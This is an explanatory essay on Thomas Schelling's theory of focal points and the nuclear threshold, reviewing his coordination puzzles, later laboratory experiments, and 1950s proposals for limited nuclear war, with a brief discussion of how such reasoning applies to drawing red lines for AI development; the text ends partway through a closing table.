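# The Nuclear Threshold as a Focal Point: Schelling's Argument and Its Use in Drawing Lines for AI

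## Why wars need limits that both sides can recognise

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, even though nuclear-armed countries have since fought long wars and lost some of them. The American economist Thomas Schelling (1921–2016) gave one of the best-known explanations, based on the nuclear threshold, the line between using no nuclear weapons and using any, whatever their size. He argued that this line keeps wars limited because both sides can see it, each knows that the other sees it, and neither can find another obvious place to stop. Strategists also call it the firebreak, after the strip of bare ground that stops a forest fire from spreading.

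Schelling's explanation of the nuclear threshold comes from a general theory of how people who cannot talk to each other, or do not trust each other's word, still manage to settle on the same thing. It depends little on the physics of the bomb.

### What enemies have in common

In a limited war, each side holds back some of the force it could use, on condition that the other does too. Enemies have reason to do this because, as Schelling (1960) pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict*, their interests are wholly opposed only in a war of complete extermination. In any other war there are outcomes that both would hate, and a government can badly want to win while also wanting its cities to be standing at the end. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of a later book, Schelling wrote that this shared interest may lie only in "the avoidance of mutual damage".

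Two enemies may both want to limit a war and still fail to agree on a limit. Once they are fighting, they have few ways of talking, and a government that offers to discuss limits may look desperate for a way out. Neither side trusts the other to keep an agreement. Before the war, one side may also prefer to leave the limits undecided. Schelling's example was the American threat to answer a local attack with atomic weapons. Washington would be readier to carry out that threat if it thought the exchange would stay limited, so Moscow had a reason to refuse all talk of limits, even though it would badly need them once war began.

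Any restraint then has to rest on what each side expects of the other. The treatment of prisoners is an old example. An army that kills its captives can expect the enemy to do the same, so feeding them instead gives it some hope of getting its own men back. Schelling observed in *Arms and Influence* that armies that gave no quarter had usually expected none. Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reprints the relevant passages.

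Each side's expectations depend on the other's. Suppose two countries at war have so far left each other's ports alone. Each will continue to do so only while it expects the other to do the same. A commander who suspects that the enemy is about to bomb his ports has a reason to bomb first, and the enemy, who can work this out, has a reason to suspect him. Both may want the ports left alone and still end up bombing them. To avoid this, they need some way to reach the same expectations about what each will do.

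### A couple in a department store

Schelling explained how this can happen with the example of a man who loses his wife in a department store. They have made no plan for where to meet and, long before mobile phones, have no way to call each other. Neither minds much where they meet, as long as both go to the same place. In game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, this is a coordination problem, in which several choices would work but only if both people make the same one.

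The husband cannot find his wife by asking himself where she would like to go, because she will go where she thinks he will go. He has to ask where she expects him to expect her to go, and so on without end. This reasoning never settles on a place by itself. The couple can still meet if some place in the store strikes both of them as the obvious one, and each is confident that the other will think of it too. Schelling's whimsical example was the lost-and-found counter.

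The lost-and-found counter is then a focal point, an outcome that people converge on without agreeing to it because each expects the others to find it obvious. A focal point must be salient, which means it stands out from the alternatives to everyone concerned. It needs no other merit, so the counter can be inconvenient to reach. But it must be unique, because in a store with three such counters the couple wouldn't know which to choose. Salience also depends on who is looking. Schelling remarked that ordinary people lost in a circular field might all head for the centre, but that in an irregular field only someone versed in mathematics would expect to meet a companion at the centre of gravity.

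Each person also needs to know that the other recognises the place as the obvious one. Suppose a husband and wife lose each other in a store where a sign tells separated customers to meet at the information booth. If each read the sign alone, neither knows that the other has seen it, so each has some reason to look elsewhere. If they walked past it together and joked about it, each knows about the sign, knows that the other knows, knows that the other knows this as well, and so on without end. This is called common knowledge, and it lets the couple stop guessing.

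The couple don't have to like the meeting place equally. The wife might have a bad knee, and the booth might be three floors below her but ten steps from her husband. If they could talk, she would ask him to come up, but they can't, so she goes down. Schelling called this tacit bargaining, which means reaching terms through actions and shared expectations, with little or no direct communication. The terms can be quite unfair. When he tried similar puzzles on an informal sample of people, they coordinated far more often than chance would allow, and those who did badly out of the obvious answer often accepted it anyway.

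### From meeting to stopping

Schelling thought that enemies at war, who have to stop somewhere, face a problem much like that of people trying to meet. A haggler who has been demanding 60 per cent of some sum can come down to 50 and hold there, because both parties recognise an even split as a place where a person might make a stand. If he comes down to 49, the other party will conclude that he is still giving way and will wait for further concessions. The difference in money is trivial, but it greatly changes what each side expects, because nothing sets 49 apart from 48.

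A retreating army is in much the same position. It can fall back to a river and expect the enemy to expect a stand there. Once it has retreated half a mile past the river, neither side can tell from the terrain where the retreat will end.

Schelling concluded from this that a tacit limit has to differ from its alternatives in kind, not just in degree. The way enemies communicate also supports this conclusion. During a war, each side proposes a limit mostly by acting on it, and no air force can convey detailed exceptions through its choice of targets. Enemies can communicate simple rules this way, but not more complicated ones, even when those would be fairer to both sides.

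Schelling thought the theory gave some idea of where to look for a limit, but no assurance that the enemies would find one. As evidence that they could, he pointed to the Korean War of 1950–53, which had stayed limited, and to the absence of gas warfare in the Second World War. He thought these two facts more persuasive than anything in his own analysis.

### Bombs small enough for a battlefield

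The yield of a nuclear weapon is its explosive energy, stated as the equivalent weight of TNT. When President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima, he put the bomb's power at more than 20,000 tons of TNT, or 20 kilotons (Reinhardt, *Nuclear Weapons and Limited Warfare*, 1964). The hydrogen bombs of the 1950s had yields of up to millions of tons. Either sort of weapon could wreck a city and was easy to distinguish from an artillery shell.

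Over the same decade, though, weapon designers also developed smaller, tactical nuclear weapons for use against military forces on or near a battlefield. These included nuclear depth charges, air-to-air nuclear rockets, and warheads that ground troops could handle with modest equipment. Schelling (2005) noted in *An Astonishing Sixty Years* that by the end of the Eisenhower administration in January 1961, designers could make a nuclear weapon with a smaller yield than the largest conventional explosives, so the two classes of weapon overlapped in size.

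Some people in Washington concluded that nuclear weapons could be used like any others. In late 1953 President Eisenhower approved a national security document under which nuclear weapons would be "as available for use as other munitions" in the event of hostilities. In March 1955 he told a questioner that he saw no reason not to use them on strictly military targets, just as one would use a bullet. Schelling considered the first statement more rhetoric than fact and the second more an exhortation than a policy decision, but both show that the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons was in dispute.

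Governments were meanwhile trying to work out what a limited war would look like. The encyclopedia article *Limited War* describes a detailed doctrine of limited war as peculiar to the nuclear age, and traces it to a deep fear of nuclear war and a belief that governments would have to design the limits carefully. Planners who hoped to keep a future war short of hydrogen bombs could draw the line at no nuclear weapons, or somewhere further along, such as at small ones used only against troops. An officer who compared blast and heat could reasonably argue that a small nuclear shell was just more artillery, and that the line might as well go further along, but Schelling replied that blast and heat were the wrong things to compare.

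### Schelling and his claim

Schelling came to military strategy from economics. Between 1948 and 1953 he worked on the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for rebuilding Western Europe, and then in the White House and the president's executive office. He took his doctorate at Harvard in 1951 and later taught at Yale. In 1956 he began a long association with the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the American military, and in 1958 he became a professor at Harvard. In 2005 he shared the Nobel memorial prize in economics with the game theorist Robert Aumann.

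Schelling set out his theory of tacit bargaining in a 1957 article and applied it to nuclear weapons in a 1959 RAND paper, *Nuclear Weapons and Limited War*. He included both in *The Strategy of Conflict* in 1960, the second as an appendix. *Arms and Influence*, published in 1966, says much more about how the Korean War stayed limited. In December 2005 he gave his Nobel lecture on the sixty years in which nobody had used nuclear weapons in war.

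Schelling argues that enemies who cannot negotiate can keep only to a limit that each expects the other to recognise and respect. "No nuclear weapons" is such a limit, because it is simple and unique. A cap on the size, number or targets of nuclear weapons is a much poorer one, because any cap one side might pick has close alternatives that would serve just as well. So a government that uses even a very small nuclear weapon gives up the one limit that both sides could be sure of recognising.

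In 1966 Schelling asked why a one-kiloton nuclear bomb should be so different from the same weight of ordinary explosive dropped in a single attack. His answer, in the passages that Isegoria reprints, was "Everybody knows the difference." On his theory this is most of the argument, because a limit consists of what everybody knows and knows that everybody else knows.

Schelling did not claim that crossing the line would always be wrong. In the 1960 appendix, he accepted that a government might regard the line as a nuisance, and even suggested ways to wear it down. In July 1961, while the Soviet Union was pressing the Western powers over West Berlin, he wrote a memo on how the United States might use nuclear weapons there, and President Kennedy read it. According to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (Gavin, 2026), Schelling wanted any such use to raise the Soviet leaders' sense of risk and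 considered the destruction of targets incidental. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official under Kennedy, later objected that if the Americans used three weapons, the Soviets might use six, and the Americans would then use twelve.

Nitze meant this as a criticism, but it closely resembles Schelling's own reasoning about why there is no natural place to stop after the first explosion. Gavin sees a contradiction in the memo between Schelling's wish to make the nuclear rivalry safer and his wish to exploit its dangers. The memo also shows that a person can believe the line is real and still plan to cross it.

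### Why the argument has come back with AI

The governments and companies that build advanced AI are in a partly similar position. They compete, they have reason to doubt each other's promises, and some might accept a limit if they could count on their rivals to accept it too. AI systems also improve gradually, much as nuclear weapons gradually shrank, so anyone who proposes a line has to explain why it should go there and not a little further on. Gavin asks whether the way the United States and the Soviet Union avoided nuclear war holds lessons for America and China today, and names AI among the technologies that now raise fears of instability.

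People have already proposed several lines for AI. One is a threshold for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train an AI model. Another is a rule that only a human may decide to use nuclear weapons. There are also many proposed AI red lines, which are absolute limits on how people may build or use AI, or on how it may behave.

Gavin doubts that the properties of a technology determine whether rivals hold back. On his account, the Berlin crisis ended through a political accommodation centred on an American promise to keep West Germany from having nuclear weapons, and the strategists' theories of stability contributed little. If he is right, a well-chosen line is at most part of what restrains rivals.

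Schelling's argument implies five tests for whether a limit will be easier to hold than others: it is a difference in kind, it is unique, the parties recognise it in common, they can see a breach, and there is no obvious stopping place beyond it. A second stopping place weakens the first, because a government that can see one further on has less to fear from passing the first. As Schelling put it in the 1960 appendix, a limit gains authority from each side's lack of confidence about what limits, if any, the two could find after it had gone.

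## Schelling's coordination games and later laboratory tests

In chapter 3 of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling used pencil-and-paper puzzles to test whether people who cannot communicate with each other will find the same stopping place. He gave the puzzles to what he called an unscientific sample of respondents.

In Schelling's simplest puzzle, two people each name heads or tails and win a prize if they match. Of 42 people, 36 said heads. A random pair from that group would have matched about 75 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent if everyone had tossed a coin. People beat chance by more when they had more choices. When Schelling asked 41 people to tick one of sixteen squares in a grid, 24 ticked the upper left corner, so a random pair would have matched on that square about a third of the time. Random guessing would have produced a match one time in sixteen. When he let people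 write any positive number, two-fifths wrote 1.

Another puzzle was to meet somebody in New York City without having agreed on a place or time. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling thought his respondents might have picked Grand Central because they were in New Haven, Connecticut, whose trains run there. People who knew New York only from films might well have converged on a different place, or not converged at all.

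He also varied the puzzles to see what made an answer obvious. On a map with one house and many crossroads, eleven people chose the house and so met each other. Four chose crossroads, each a different one. On a map with many houses and one crossroads, people chose the crossroads. Houses may be more noticeable than crossroads, but a house works as a meeting place only if, like the lost-and-found counter, it is the only one.

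### When the obvious answer favours one side

The players in these puzzles don't care which answer they match on, but enemies usually do. For example, a rule against nuclear weapons favours the side with the stronger conventional army. Schelling therefore rewrote the coin puzzle for two players, A and B. Matching on heads pays $3 to A and $2 to B, matching on tails pays $2 to A and $3 to B, and a mismatch pays nothing.

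Let *q* be the probability that B chooses heads. A can expect 3*q* dollars from heads and 2(1 − *q*) from tails, so A should choose heads if 3*q* ≥ 2(1 − *q*), which means *q* ≥ 0.4. Now let *p* be the probability that A chooses heads. B can expect 2*p* from heads and 3(1 − *p*) from tails, and should choose heads only if *p* ≥ 0.6. B needs more confidence than A does that the other player will choose heads, because B gets less from agreeing on heads than from agreeing on tails.

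Of Schelling's respondents, 16 of 22 A's (*p* ≈ 0.73) and 15 of 22 B's (*q* ≈ 0.68) chose heads. Both figures are above the thresholds, so heads was the better choice in either role. A random pair would have matched about 58 per cent of the time, with A averaging $1.66 and B $1.25. If everyone had tossed a coin, both would have averaged $1.25, so the whole gain from coordinating went to the A's. Even so, choosing tails was a mistake for a B, because against those A's it was worth about $0.82, compared with about $1.45 for heads.

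Schelling assigned three players the letters A, B and C, one each, and asked them to write the three letters in some order. If all three lists agreed, the player whose letter came first got $3, the next $2 and the last $1. Alphabetical order is a more compelling convention than heads before tails, and it worked better. Of the 16 players assigned C, 14 wrote ABC, although that order offered them the smallest prize.

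### A river and a tax bill

In the puzzle closest to war, two commanders shared a map, and each wanted as much land as possible without a fight. Each had to order troops to a line without knowing the other's orders. The troops would fight if the lines overlapped or left much empty ground between them. On each side, 14 people drew their line exactly along the river. The 15 people who avoided the river drew 14 different lines, and only one of the 56 possible pairings among them would have prevented a fight. The map also had roads, but there were several, and neither commander could tell which one the other would have in mind.

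(The counts on page 63 do not quite add up. A scanned copy gives 14 of 22 people on one side and 14 of 23 on the other, which would leave 17 away from the river. Schelling's 56 pairings are eight times seven, so the 23 should probably be 21.)

This is good evidence that a limit is hard to replace, because people who gave up the river did not settle on a second-best line. Schelling also proposed a similar exercise in which participants write down a limit on nuclear weapons.

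In another puzzle, two people with yearly incomes of $100 and $150 must pay $25 in tax between them, and each writes down a share without consulting the other. If the shares add up to less than $25, each has to pay the full $25. Seven of the ten people with the lower income and five of the six with the higher one chose to pay in proportion to income, $10 and $15. The problem is logically the same as dividing a sum of money, and when Schelling gave people $100 to divide, 36 of 40 claimed exactly half. Mentioning incomes was enough to move the focal point from an equal split to a proportional one. A graduated tax might have been fairer still, but no single rate of graduation is obvious.

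Schelling then added details about family size, spending habits and so on, and most people in both income groups went back to an even split. He thought the extra data were noise that drowned out the finer signal, leaving only the cruder one for equality. Any of the new facts might have justified some division, but together they gave the two people no way to pick the same one. This suggests that people would struggle to coordinate on a limit with many conditions, such as a cap on yield with exceptions for certain targets. Schelling also noticed that a negotiator who dislikes the obvious outcome can exploit this effect by supplying several definitions of every term until the outcome stops being obvious.

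An outsider can also create a focal point. In one puzzle, a man had lost $16 and another had found it. The finder demanded half, and the owner offered $2. A mediator with no power over either suggested $11 for the owner and $5 for the finder, then left. All eight people playing the owner and all seven playing the finder wrote down those figures.

### Distinct options and famous ones

Schelling's sample did not show why people matched. Some may have said heads because it came to mind first, without thinking about the other player. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden began the controlled work on this question in *The Nature of Salience* (1994). To separate the possible explanations, they asked people to pick whichever option they liked, then paid them to guess what someone else had picked. Researchers can compare both sets of answers with what people choose when they are trying to match. In their review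 of the field, *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (2020), Isoni, Sugden and Zheng report that others have widely replicated the basic result that people find focal points easily when their interests coincide.

People don't find every focal point. Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, offered pairs of San Diego undergraduates $5 each for choosing the same item from a list of three. Each student shuffled cards bearing the items, so that pairs could not coordinate by choosing the first in the list. When the items were James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce and Tianjin, 64 per cent chose Tianjin, the one city, over two obscure American presidents. When the presidents were Abraham Lincoln and George Washington, only 22 per cent chose Tianjin, and the rest divided almost evenly between the two men. When Shanghai, which is more famous,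 replaced Tianjin, the students' choices split across the three options about as chance would predict.

The students could see which item was different. When Gneezy and Rottenstreich paid others to name the odd one out, 80 per cent picked Tianjin from the list with Lincoln and Washington. In the coordination game, players seem to have started wondering which of the famous names the other player would find more striking. This qualifies Schelling's finding about houses and crossroads, because being the only one of its kind helps less when the alternatives are famous. A newly drawn limit may be distinct like the nuclear threshold but lack its fame.

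### How a ten-cent difference can ruin coordination

*The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) reports the most awkward result for Schelling. Participants imagined that they and a University of Chicago student were each choosing between Chicago's Sears Tower, then world famous, and the little-known AT&T Building across the street. If both chose the same building, each would get $100. Nine in ten participants chose the Sears Tower. In another version, meeting at the Sears Tower gave Player 1 $100 and Player 2 $101, while meeting at the AT&T Building gave them the reverse. Only about six in ten then chose the Sears Tower.

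That money was imaginary, but Crawford and colleagues also had students play for real money with the plain labels X and Y, where X is more salient. The table gives the choices in both experiments, as reported in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, and the share of random pairs that would match. Where the payoffs differ, Player 2 gets the larger amount if both players choose the salient option.

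| Game | Payoffs from matching | Player 1 chose salient option | Player 2 chose salient option | Pairs matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skyscrapers (unpaid) | $100 each | 90% | 90% | 82% |
| | $100 and $101 | 61% | 58% | 52% |
| | $100 and $110 | 50% | 47% | 50% |
| X and Y (paid) | $5 each | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| | $5 and $5.10 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| | $5 and $6 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| | $5 and $10 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

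When the payoffs differed by ten cents, the students did worse than if they had tossed coins. Most players in both roles chose the option that was better for the other person, so greed cannot explain their failure to coordinate. When the difference was $1 or $5, most chose the option that was better for themselves, and again they often failed to coordinate.

*Structural Models* explains the reversal by supposing that players first guess what an unreflective partner would do, and expect that partner to lean towards the higher payoff. When the payoffs differ by only ten cents, it makes sense to go along with the partner. When the gap is larger, some players will gamble on their own favourite. In both cases they are comparing payoffs instead of looking at the label. Schelling thought players could instead accept the smaller share if the clue pointed to it, as long as the conflict was small compared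 with the gain from agreeing. A rival theory, team reasoning, is closer to his view. It holds that each player looks for a rule that would serve them both if both followed it, and then follows that rule.

### Dividing things on a table

Perhaps X and Y were poor labels because nothing about them suggested who should get what. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013), in *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, gave their players something more like a real dispute. Two players saw a grid with their bases on opposite sides and discs worth different sums of money in between. Each claimed discs without knowing what the other had claimed. If they had no claims in common, both kept what they had claimed, and otherwise both got nothing. In some layouts each disc was closer to one base than the other, and in others every disc was equally far from both. The money at stake was the same, so any difference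 in results had to come from the arrangement.

Nearness was a good focal point. With two discs worth £6 and £5, about three-quarters of players claimed the nearer disc, even when it was the less valuable one. In their review, Isoni and colleagues report the results as the share of the available money that players could expect to collect. When the two discs had equal values, nearness raised this share from 47 to 84 per cent. The gain shrank as the values became more unequal. Nearness raised the share from 49 to 65 per cent for discs worth £6 and £5, and from 46 to 51 per cent for discs worth £8 and £3. At £10 and £1, the share was 35 per cent without nearness as a guide and 37 per cent with it, which is not a reliable difference.

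So a natural-looking cue can still help players coordinate under a conflict of interest that would make an arbitrary cue fail, though it becomes less effective as the conflict grows. A 2020 experiment replicated these findings and also separated unequal payoffs from conflicting preferences, which usually occur together. In its "pizza night" game, one player gets more than the other whichever way they coordinate, but they have no reason to disagree about which way to choose. Players coordinated more often in this game than when each had a different favourite, even with payoffs as unequal as 17 and 4. This suggests that coordination suffers mainly because players want different agreements, rather than because they receive unequal amounts.

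The latest test in this series, *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2025), changed the rules so that each player kept every disc that only he or she had claimed. A player could then never lose by claiming everything, but if both did so, both got nothing. One hundred people played 24 of these games. Between 35 and 63 per cent claimed everything, depending on the game, and they were a majority in only four games. Most of the others claimed a share that would have divided the discs as evenly as possible with none left over, and they claimed discs near them more often than distant ones. This looks like team reasoning by at least a large minority of players.

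Isoni and colleagues also found that players sometimes did not take the advantage the layout gave them. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden had seen similar modesty in 1992, when they dealt cards to pairs of players and made the four aces together worth £10. Among players who held three aces, 52 per cent claimed only £5 and 12 per cent claimed £7.50, the share that matched their aces. Some claimed £6, a compromise between the two.

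### From students to governments

Schelling wrote that his games showed tacit coordination to be "a real possibility", and in some settings a remarkably reliable one. When interests conflict, the later experiments support the first claim much better than the second. There is also no reason to think that two governments would match at the rates found in the experiments, such as 58 or 38 per cent, and a pair of nuclear powers may get only one attempt.

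These experiments used small sums, and a government facing the loss of its cities may care very little whether a limit slightly favours the enemy. But the ten-cent difference that disrupted coordination among Crawford's students was only 2 per cent of the prize. The review by Isoni and colleagues also describes a test by Melanie Parravano and Odile Poulsen of whether larger prizes help. Tripling the stakes, which still left them far below those of a war, made people choose the salient option more often when their interests coincided, but not when they conflicted.

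Governments have some advantages over the students. They usually decide in groups, and when Stefania Sitzia and Jiwei Zheng let pairs of people play as one side, the pairs chose the focal option more often than individuals did. Governments also know what happened in earlier wars, whereas experimenters usually have strangers play only once, so that there is no precedent. The experiments are therefore a better guide to how a limit might first arise than to how well it holds after governments have observed it for decades.

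Governments can also sometimes talk to each other. Russell Cooper and colleagues had players choose between one outcome worth 600 points to the first player and 200 to the second, and another worth the reverse. With no communication, they settled on the first player's favourite 19 per cent of the time. When the first player could send a single non-binding message, they did so 96 per cent of the time. When Isoni, Poulsen, Sugden and Tsutsui gave people 90 seconds to trade proposals over the discs, the players first made sure that no money went to waste, then tried to divide it evenly. The layout mattered only when several divisions were equally good on both counts. Schelling had expected such clues to matter more in open negotiation, and this evidence suggests that he underestimated the role of fairness there.

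Rival governments may also have less in common than two students in the same class. Matthew Jackson and Yiqing Xing found that Indian participants were more willing than Americans to follow a prompt towards an unequal outcome, while Americans responded more to a prompt towards an equal one. Each student in Crawford's experiment also knew exactly what the other stood to gain, which no government knows about its enemy. When Isoni and his co-authors withheld this information in the disc game, players relied less on nearness, although hiding the conflict might have been expected to help.

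## The 1950s proposals to limit nuclear war by weapon size

During the 1950s several Western strategists argued that two countries could keep a nuclear war limited. They proposed limits on the yield of the weapons, the kind of target or the area of the fighting. Schelling doubted that such limits would hold and explained why in the 1959 paper that became Appendix A of *The Strategy of Conflict*.

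The Eisenhower administration did not want a line between nuclear and other weapons. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, told the National Security Council in February 1953 that the Soviet Union had managed to set atomic weapons apart from all others, and that the United States should break down this "false distinction". In January 1954 he gave a speech threatening massive retaliation against aggressors. The RAND strategist Bernard Brodie (1965), in *Escalation and the Nuclear Option*, read it mainly as a warning to China not to restart the Korean War. Eisenhower's 1955 remark about bullets came during a crisis over Quemoy, a small island just off the Chinese coast that Nationalist forces held. Brodie recalled that when a second crisis broke out there in 1958, some people still insisted that the United States should intervene with nuclear weapons or not at all.

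### A nuclear war with rules

The threat of massive retaliation became harder to believe as the Soviet Union built hydrogen bombs and long-range bombers. If an American president could answer a minor attack only by starting an all-out war, he would probably let the attack succeed, and the Soviet leaders would know this. Kilgour and Zagare note that much of the modern theory of limited war came from theorists dissatisfied with Eisenhower's policy.

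Henry Kissinger, a Harvard political scientist who later became secretary of state, wrote the best-known plan for a middle course, *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* (1957). He expected small, self-contained units, moving mostly by air, to fight in and around each other's territory with no fixed front. Neither side would have much use for very large bombs, and cities and airfields would no longer be the most suitable targets. He thought Americans would be better at this kind of war because it would require a kind of initiative that Soviet society did not encourage.

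Kissinger thought the limits on a war had to be set deliberately. He suggested that both sides might spare the bases of the other's strategic bombers, and towns above a certain size or beyond a certain distance from the battle. He thought they could limit the size of weapons too. He wanted the United States to say in advance what it understood by a limited war, even if the Soviet Union did not, and diplomats to keep talking after the shooting started. In a passage that Arms Control Wonk (2010) reprints, he hoped that disarmament negotiations could win some Soviet acceptance of the doctrine.

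Rear Admiral Sir Anthony Buzzard, a former director of British naval intelligence, had already proposed a similar scheme, which he called graduated deterrence, in articles published in 1956. The West would reserve hydrogen bombs and attacks on cities for responding to an all-out attack. It would respond to lesser attacks by using smaller atomic weapons on enemy forces in and near the battle area, and it would announce this distinction between tactical and strategic use beforehand. According to Kissinger, British critics objected that nobody could enforce the distinction and that a milder threat would tempt the Soviet Union to take more risks. Kissinger thought these objections contradicted each other, since Soviet leaders would have little reason to feel safer if they expected the distinction to collapse.

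Ruhl (2020) found in *It's better to forget physics* that the theorists of limited nuclear war openly called the category of tactical nuclear weapons "arbitrary" and "illogical", but still considered it crucial. Schelling would not have objected to a line for being arbitrary, but he disagreed with them about whether two enemies would settle on the same one.

It was hard to say how big a tactical weapon was. Reinhardt's RAND paper cites a published yield of 20 to 40 tons of TNT for one such weapon. It also quotes a deputy secretary of defense who told a veterans' convention that the typical tactical weapon had several times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, which would be more than a thousand times the published figure. The weapons also failed to reassure the people they were supposed to defend. In 1955 NATO held an exercise called Carte Blanche, partly to show West Germans that tactical nuclear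 weapons could protect their country, but by Kissinger's own account it mostly showed them how much damage the weapons would do.

Other strategists criticized the theory. William Kaufmann, reviewing Kissinger's book in 1958, complained that it never considered how people at home and abroad felt about nuclear weapons. Albert Wohlstetter, in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, listed Kissinger and Buzzard among the many writers who assumed that neither side would dare to launch an all-out attack. If that assumption was wrong, a limited nuclear war would be very hard to keep limited, because each side would have a reason to strike the other's bombers first.

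Kissinger changed his mind within about three years. His article "Limited War: Conventional or Nuclear? A Reappraisal" appeared in the autumn 1960 issue of *Daedalus*, on *Arms Control*, and in *The Necessity for Choice*, which followed soon afterwards, he put much more weight on conventional forces. The Harvard Crimson summed up his new position as finite deterrence with a build-up of local forces for limited wars. One of his reasons was that the American services and their allies could not agree among themselves on what a limited nuclear war would be. Their failure to agree, even though they could talk freely, is telling evidence for Schelling's side.

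Kissinger later returned to the idea as President Nixon's national security adviser. By late 1971, a pre-emptive American strike on the Soviet bloc would have involved some 4,200 nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Limited Nuclear War*. Nixon was reportedly appalled by a briefing on the war plans, and Kissinger asked the Pentagon to study smaller options. He proposed a broad range of limited attacks intended to end a war at the lowest possible level, in a memorandum to Nixon quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Too Mild a Nuclear Option*. He kept the large attacks in the plan in case escalation got out of control.

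### Where a limit gets its authority

Schelling began Appendix A by conceding his opponents' main point, that the new small weapons left little technical reason to treat nuclear weapons as a separate class. He also recognised that people around the world were revolted by nuclear weapons and that using them would be politically damaging. But he sought a different basis for the distinction, in the relations between two enemies trying to keep a war limited.

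Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist, later defended the view that a small nuclear bomb is just another weapon. A 1966 survey of the debate from the U.S. Naval Institute quotes him asking what difference it makes whether one takes out a bridge with a nuclear weapon or with axes and shovels. The bridge is destroyed either way, but the enemy has to guess what else is coming, and will guess very differently if the weapon was nuclear.

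Schelling used national borders to show that a limit can work without a physical difference behind it. The land a hundred miles north of the Soviet-Iranian border is much like the land a hundred miles south of it, yet an army that went even a few miles into the Soviet Union would change the war dramatically. Schelling argued that a government treats a small incursion as a new kind of war because, once it has tolerated foreign troops five miles inside its territory, neither side can see any obvious reason for them to stop there. No legal authority obliges the government to respond this way, so in his view the comparison with nuclear weapons holds even if borders are legal facts and the line around nuclear weapons is a fiction.

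Nationality works in much the same way. The arrival of Chinese soldiers in a war matters a great deal, even if they are no more dangerous than North Korean ones. Schelling also observed that the United States had sent equipment but no troops to the war in Indochina, and equipment and advisers but no combat troops to the civil war in Greece. Governments took the distinction between equipment and troops seriously, even though an economist could argue that it is meaningless because guns and soldiers are interchangeable military resources.

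This led Schelling to a claim that sounds circular: "What makes atomic weapons different is a powerful tradition that they are different." He compared them with bows and arrows, which also kill and maim. Everyone expects an army to use bows and arrows if they help at all, because armies always have. By 1959 everyone shared a self-sustaining expectation that a government might *not* use nuclear weapons, even where they would give it an advantage and even after it had declared itself ready to use them.

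Some physical, legal or moral difference usually has to draw people's attention to a line first, but after that, Schelling wrote, "the authority is in the expectations themselves". Designers therefore cannot abolish the nuclear threshold merely by making bombs smaller, because the threshold never depended on their being large. It could, however, disappear without any change in the weapons if governments stopped expecting each other to respect it.

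### Why a cap on yield is hard to hold

Kissinger and Buzzard could point out that more varied weapons gave governments more limits to choose from. Schelling thought this variety made things worse, because yields, targets and means of delivery now varied almost continuously and no particular limit stood out.

Suppose one side decides to use nothing above 10 kilotons and sets off weapons of 3, 5 and 8 kilotons on a battlefield. The enemy may conclude that the cap is 8, 10 or 20 kilotons, that the rule concerns the targets, or that there is no rule and larger bombs are coming. If the enemy's most convenient weapon yields 12 kilotons, it can use that weapon in good faith, and the first side must then decide whether the enemy has broken a limit it may never have noticed.

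Schelling said that a limit has to be qualitative not only so that violations are easy to recognise and one's own commanders obey, but also because crossing it must be an overt and dramatic act that exposes both sides to the danger that they will not find another limit. Even if both governments could measure every explosion to the nearest ton, going from 10 kilotons to 12 would not be dramatic. Conversely, a qualitative limit can be crossed in ways the enemy may not be able to prove, as when a foreign air force crosses a line of nationality by secretly joining a war under another country's markings.

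Schelling proposed an exercise in which a group of people each write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons, without consulting one another, and win a prize only if they all write the same one. He listed nine features that a limit might specify, including the size of the weapons, who can use them, how often, on what targets, and whether with or without warning. If each feature had only two settings, there would be 512 possible rules, and two people choosing at random would match once in 512 attempts on average. Schelling predicted that people who wrote elaborate rules would match few others or none, and that people would converge only on simple and distinct limits.

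Schelling didn't claim that the exercise could prove which limits would be stable in a war. It would also leave open whether people would settle on a limit at all, because he allowed them to write "no limits at all" as well as "no nuclear weapons", and both answers are simple and unique. A group whose members all wrote "no limits at all" would win the prize and support his theory, but their shared answer would be dangerous in a crisis.

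### What the first bomb would decide

Schelling concluded that the distinction between nuclear and other weapons is real in the sense that matters for limiting war, and that governments can deliberately strengthen or erode it. An agreement to suspend nuclear tests would strengthen it, and so would merely discussing one at length. A government that wanted the freedom to use nuclear weapons could erode the distinction beforehand, for example by using nuclear explosives to move earth on construction projects. Schelling thought such a government should do this, so that the enemy would not take its first use of a nuclear weapon as a sign that it had abandoned all limits.

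He also concluded that the main inhibition might disappear with the first use. A government that used nuclear weapons in one war because they were convenient could not count on both sides to abstain in the next. Other limits might disappear at the same time. Warships, for instance, might have been safe from certain kinds of attack only because everyone had assumed the war would stay non-nuclear.

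A government using nuclear weapons for the first time should therefore worry at least as much about the precedent as about the battle. For example, Schelling argued that if the United States used nuclear weapons to defend the island of Quemoy, the island's fate would matter much less than the pattern the two sides set for later nuclear wars. He compared this to a teacher whose pupil pulls a switchblade during an argument. The teacher now has to deal mainly with the knife, whatever the argument was about.

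Finally, Chinese or Soviet leaders would be in the same position. They would consider whether a nuclear reply would help them take Quemoy, but they would also want to avoid a submissive role and might reply simply to establish that they were equals. A bomb chosen for its small, precise military effect could therefore provoke a reply that had little to do with that effect. Kissinger's rules for sparing towns and bomber bases concern the conduct of the battle and offer no way to settle this contest over status.

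### Five tests for a limit

The five tests follow from the argument in Appendix A, though the appendix contains no checklist. The table gives the reasoning behind each test and an example of a limit that would fail it.

| Test | Why it matters | A limit that fails |
|---|---|---|
| It is a difference in kind | A small step past a line of degree looks like more of the same | No weapon above 10 kilotons |
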